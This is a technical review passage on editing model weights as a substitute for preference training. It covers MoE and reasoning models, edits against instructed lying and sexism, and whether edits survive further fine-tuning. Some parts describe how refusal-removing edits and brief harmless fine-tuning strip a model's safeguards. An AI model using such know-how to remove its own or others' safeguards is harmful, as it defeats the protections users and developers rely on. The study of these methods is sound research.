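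The experiment shows that a checkpoint difference can transfer a full course of post-training to a new 70B base model. It doesn't isolate preference training, since the difference also includes supervised fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues' extrapolation method comes closer to isolating it, because one of the twelve public models they improved was a 70B model already trained with DPO. However, their edit improved on that DPO training rather than replacing it.

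Cost does not justify the missing comparisons. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes DPO runs on Llama-3.3-70B that took at most four hours on 32 GPUs, or at most about $256 at the $2 per GPU-hour that the Olmo 3 developers assume. Developers of open models also still use DPO at this scale. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports tests of DPO's learning rate, β and batch size for a model family that includes a 70B version.

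A fair comparison would have to tune both DPO and the edit. In one of the Llama-3.3-70B runs, DPO with β = 0.05 made the model end its answers by counting upwards or repeating itself. The developers had to raise β to 0.2, which they had not needed to do for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models replace each MLP block with several smaller ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. None of the comparisons in the table of tested sizes used such a model.

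In principle, a projection edit carries over easily to mixture-of-experts models. If two experts with output matrices W₁ and W₂ process a token, the block adds g₁W₁a₁ + g₂W₂a₂ to the residual stream, where g₁ and g₂ are the router's weights. Replacing every expert's matrix W with (I − P)W removes the unwanted directions from the sum, whichever experts the router picks. But the edit also changes the input to later routers, so they may pick different experts. That switch is abrupt, and a gradient calculated before the edit can't predict it.

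Pandey's study includes one mixture-of-experts model, Mixtral, which has 47 billion weights and uses about 13 billion for each token. Of the 32 attention heads most involved in sycophancy, 23 were also among the 32 most involved in judging whether statements are false. The overlap was similar in ordinary models. But because this result concerns attention heads, it provides little evidence about editing the experts.

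### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *ThinkEdit* (Sun, Yan and Weng, 2025) applied a projection edit to three of them, with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion weights. These models sometimes made mistakes because they reasoned too briefly. To find a direction for reasoning length, Sun and colleagues compared internal vectors from chains of over 1,000 tokens with those from chains of under 100. They then removed this direction from the output matrices of the 2% of attention heads that contributed most to short reasoning.

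A projection ignores sign, but because these heads mostly wrote in the "short" direction, deleting it moved the model the right way.

| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K): before | After | MATH-500: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 79.2% | 83.3% | 82.2% | 82.7% |
| 8B | 82.3% | 89.0% | 87.3% | 87.6% |
| 14B | 90.8% | 93.5% | 91.5% | 91.8% |

The edit helped at all three sizes, mostly on the easier problems. It lengthened the shortest chains but didn't change the average length much. Sun and colleagues compared the edited models only with the unedited ones, so we don't know whether preference training would have done better.

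Steering all layers towards longer reasoning raised the 8B model's accuracy on GSM8K by up to about 10% and lowered the 1.5B model's by about as much. Steering along a direction can therefore change the same property in two models but improve accuracy in only one.

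## Does an edited behaviour survive new prompts and further training?

Most tests of weight edits use prompts similar to those used to compute the edit, on models that have had no further training. A developer who replaces preference fine-tuning with an edit needs the edited behaviour to persist more widely, because users will phrase requests in unexpected ways and someone may well fine-tune the model again.

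### New ways of giving the same order

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, tested transfer to new prompts more thoroughly than earlier work. They wanted models to stay truthful when ordered to lie and, in a separate test, fair when ordered to be sexist.

For the first edit, they paired 25 general-knowledge questions with orders to answer falsely and with orders to answer truthfully. They then measured how active each input to each weight matrix was under the two kinds of order. If input j has average activity F under orders to lie and T under orders to tell the truth, the score of a weight W_ij on that input is proportional to

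|W_ij| · (F − T/r)

The edit shrinks, deletes or reverses the sign of the highest-scoring 4% of weights in each matrix. At the usual r = 0.37, an input's weights score above zero only if its activity under the order to lie (F) is more than about 2.7 times its comparison activity (T). With F = 6, a weight of 0.5 scores about 1.6 if T = 1 and about −1.1 if T = 3.

The scoring needs no gradients, but choosing the prompts and the strength of the edit took about 22,000 validation answers per model. The edit also depends on which 25 questions are used, since edits built from two separate sets of 25 shared only about half of the weights that had an effect.

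The sexism edit, also built from 25 questions, reduced sexist answers from 57.9% to 24.3% on average across five models. An instruction to be fair reduced them to 30.2%, and activation steering reduced them to 50.9%. Combining the edit with the instruction reduced them to 11.9%.

To test directly whether edits transfer between prompt formats, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues wrote orders to lie in seven formats, such as a system prompt, a retrieved document and a multiple-choice question. They built each edit from 200 pairs, rather than 25, in one format and tested it on the others. They built the steering vector from the same pairs and applied it at one layer. The table shows the percentage of honest answers.

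| Model | New single-turn formats: unedited | Steering | Edit | Multi-turn: unedited | Steering | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 72.9 | 90.5 | 94.6 | 68.0 | 71.9 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.4 | 63.5 | 97.0 | 21.4 | 71.5 | 90.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.3 | 93.7 | 97.9 | 60.7 | 82.6 | 86.5 |
| Falcon3-3B | 84.7 | 86.0 | 93.6 | 58.4 | 52.0 | 51.3 |
| Average | 65.3 | 83.4 | 95.8 | 52.1 | 69.5 | 73.6 |

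The edit transferred very well to new single-turn formats. Its average lead over steering is 12 points, but this falls to 5 when Llama is excluded. The edit changes many layers, so the comparison can't show that intervening on weights is better than intervening on activations.

A projection transferred much less well. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues removed each format's steering direction from the output of every layer, honesty on Qwen2.5-7B changed by −19 to +15 points, depending on the test format, and honesty on Falcon fell. Edits like ProFS may have the same weakness, which the ProFS toxicity tests could have missed because they varied the wording of prompts much less.

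In the multi-turn format, the conversation already contained a false answer when the user asked again. The edit made Llama and Qwen much more honest but Phi and Falcon slightly less so. Further tests suggest that the edit works mainly while the model reads the instruction to lie, not while it writes the answer. If so, an edited model may still repeat a false answer already in the conversation.

Transfer to other languages was uneven too. When the order to lie was in Spanish or Chinese and the user's message was in English, Phi stayed 93% to 94% honest. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 94.7% to 90.8% in Spanish and 87.4% in Chinese, about 3 points below the score with an English instruction to be honest. On a small OLMo model, the best alternative beat the edit by 5 to 9 points.

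The edit also interfered with legitimate requests for false statements, such as a story in which a character believes something untrue. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 96.7% of these requests before the edit and 68.0% after it. The drop occurred mostly because the edited model corrected the false claim. The edit had no effect on lies that a model tells under pressure without being instructed to lie. It seems to target instructions to state a falsehood, whatever the reason. Preference pairs could include stories in which the preferred answer contains the false statement, so DPO could in principle learn to allow falsehoods in fiction.

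Whether it would is unknown, because Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues compared the edit only with other training-free methods. They left out fine-tuning because it needs labelled answers and gradients. Their claim that the edit beats every alternative on all five models is doubtful. In the main results, the edit beats an honesty instruction by 3.4 points on OLMo-2-7B, but in the appendix the instruction beats the edit by 9 to 17 points on OLMo models with 7 to 32 billion weights.

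### Behaviour can return while the edit stays

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested what further training does to an edit. They wrote steering into the weights of five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit made the models refuse fewer requests, and the other made their answers shorter. Anyone with a model's weights can also use such edits to remove its safeguards.

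Glass and colleagues then fine-tuned every weight of the edited models, using either 1,024 steps of supervised training on general instruction data or about 420 steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The table shows averages over the five models.

| Stage | Refusal rate | Answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.90 | 107.8 |
| After the edit | 0.06 | 60.7 |
| Edit, then supervised training | 0.61 | 68.6 |
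| Edit, then reinforcement learning | 0.07 | 59.4 |

Supervised training undid an average of about 69% of the edit's effect on refusals across the models. The researchers estimate that only about 260 of the 262,144 training examples (roughly 0.1%) were refusals. Ordinary data can therefore restore a behaviour even if hardly any of it concerns that behaviour.

Reinforcement learning left both edits almost intact, but it also used different data, fewer than half as many steps and a tenth of the learning rate, so this result doesn't show that it is the safer kind of training.

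The edit for shorter answers survived supervised training better on average, which Glass and colleagues attribute to training data that rarely conflicted with it. All three Llama models kept the full effect, but Qwen3-14B lost most of it and SOLAR-10.7B lost all of it. Glass and colleagues don't report how supervised training changes answer length in unedited models, so some of the brevity in the Llama models may come from the training data.

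To find out whether training had reversed the edits, they measured how strongly each edited matrix W writes along the steering direction d, which is the length of the row vector dᵀW. The recovery ratio is

ρ = (‖dᵀW_tuned‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖)

This measure is 0 if the matrix writes along d as strongly as it did just after the edit, and 1 if it writes as strongly as it did before the edit. The mean across all runs was 0.004, and no run exceeded 0.02. Even where refusals came back under supervised training, the mean was only 0.010.

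Even these figures can overstate the reversal, because ρ compares lengths and ignores direction. Suppose dᵀW was originally (3, 4), which has length 5, and the edit reduced it to (0, 0). If fine-tuning then adds (0.04, −0.03), the length becomes 0.05 and ρ is 0.01. But this change is at right angles to the original vector, so none of the original pattern has returned. The real updates were close to this case, with a mean cosine of 0.071 between the change along d and the original pattern.

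Fine-tuning changes the weights so little that a small ρ is not very surprising. The update was about 0.55% as large as the original matrices' component along an average random direction, and 1.2% as large along d. Training of this length could hardly have rebuilt the deleted component even if the gradient had pointed straight back to it. The ratio shows that the behaviour returned without a reversal of the edit, but not that training tends to avoid reversing edits.

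After an edit removes one signal behind a behaviour, fine-tuning can restore the behaviour through another signal. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse is h₁ + 0.1h₂, and both signals equal 2 for a certain prompt, for a total of 2.2. Deleting h₁ leaves 0.2. Fine-tuning can then raise the coefficient of h₂ from 0.1 to 1, which brings the total to 2 even though h₁ is still missing. In a real network, the second signal could come from another direction in the residual stream, and fine-tuning could change matrices that the edit never touched. Glass and colleagues did not trace how the behaviour returned.

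Another study, *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026), gives some evidence that such routes exist. The researchers fine-tuned models on three tasks in a row and mixed in examples of appropriate refusals and appropriate help. Afterwards, refusals in Llama-3-8B no longer depended much on the single direction they measured in the trained model.

### Does preference-trained behaviour last longer?

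There appears to be no direct comparison of how well edited and DPO-trained behaviours survive further training. Such a comparison would use DPO to give one copy of a model a behaviour, use an edit to give another copy the same behaviour, and then put both through the same further training. Glass and colleagues list the lack of trained models for comparison among their study's limitations.

In their control runs, the unedited models' average refusal rate went from 0.90 to 0.94 after the same supervised training. The refusals produced by earlier training therefore survived, while the edit against them lost most of its effect. But the test favoured training, because the data included refusals, which supported the trained behaviour and opposed the edit.

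Preference-trained behaviour can also disappear quickly. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, which Meta had trained with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. After further fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, its rate of unsafe answers rose from 6% to 75%. Two versions with extra supervised safety training started at 0% and reached 60% and 86%. The fine-tuning was harsh, since it also cut general knowledge scores by more than 13 points. LoRA training on 100 examples did much less damage.

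Guo and colleagues found that the damaged models still contained a refusal signal, but a stronger signal to comply overrode it near the output. Training the models on ten safety examples reduced unsafe answers to 0%. So a trained behaviour, like an edit, can remain in the weights without controlling the answer.

The effects of some training do seem to survive further fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) compares a model trained by reinforcement learning to show beneficial traits with the same model before that training. After harmful fine-tuning, scores on three broad alignment tests fell by an average of 0.10 in the trained model and 0.36 in the earlier one. The study did not test DPO or a weight edit.

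Research on factual knowledge offers the closest comparison between edits and training. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that fine-tuning erased edited facts much more readily than facts learned in pretraining. Freezing the edited layers considerably improved retention of the edits. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports similar losses for most of the editing methods and models it covers, including closed-form edits.

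One of those methods, AlphaEdit, stores new facts in directions that the model's existing knowledge hardly uses. This protects the old facts but may make the new ones fragile, because later training can overwrite those directions without affecting the model's other knowledge. An edit that avoids interfering with other behaviours could have the same weakness. However, these results don't establish that a behaviour learned in a short DPO run would outlast an edited one, because a fact from pretraining may have appeared in many documents.

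### Directions go out of date

Further training can also change which directions an edit should target. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) repeatedly measured the direction associated with refusal while fine-tuning three models on reasoning and dialogue. The direction drifted in all three, most sharply in the first epoch.

If a behaviour's direction turns by an angle θ, deleting the old direction from a vector along the new one leaves sin²θ of that vector's squared length. That is 25% after a 30-degree turn and 75% after a 60-degree turn.

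Sun and colleagues' orthogonal-projection method removes the directions of general-ability gradients from each safety update. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO and varied how often they recalculated the subspace of these directions. Their results show how quickly such a subspace can become outdated. SimpleQA tests short factual answers, StrongREJECT tests resistance to harmful requests, and MMLU tests general knowledge. Higher scores are better on all three.

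| Subspace recalculated | SimpleQA | StrongREJECT | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 2 steps | 3.49 | 80.59 | 72.36 |
| Every 5 steps | 3.35 | 72.64 | 72.79 |
| Every 10 steps | 2.91 | 65.04 | 72.93 |
| Never | 1.50 | 65.07 | 74.93 |
| No projection | 1.57 | 63.60 | 73.43 |

A subspace calculated only once gave no protection on SimpleQA, where the model had scored 3.33 before training. But the same run had the best MMLU score, so failing to update the subspace doesn't lower every score. The directions in the subspace come from gradients for general abilities, so they are only an analogy for the directions of a behaviour.

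The angle between the old and new directions does not reliably measure lost behaviour either. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that training on example refusals turned the refusal direction more than copying the original model's outputs did, but also left the models less likely to help with harmful requests. A large angle is a reason to recalculate the edit, but only testing the model's answers can show whether the behaviour has changed.

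A developer should therefore apply an edit after the last stage of training and test the behaviour again after every later update. If the behaviour has returned, the developer has to calculate new directions from the updated model, because applying the old projection again would remove almost nothing.

Adding a new deletion after each update would gradually remove more of what the model can represent. To avoid this, the developer can keep an unedited copy for training and apply one edit to each release. Other people who fine-tune the model after its release can't do this because they start from the edited weights, and they may never repeat the test.
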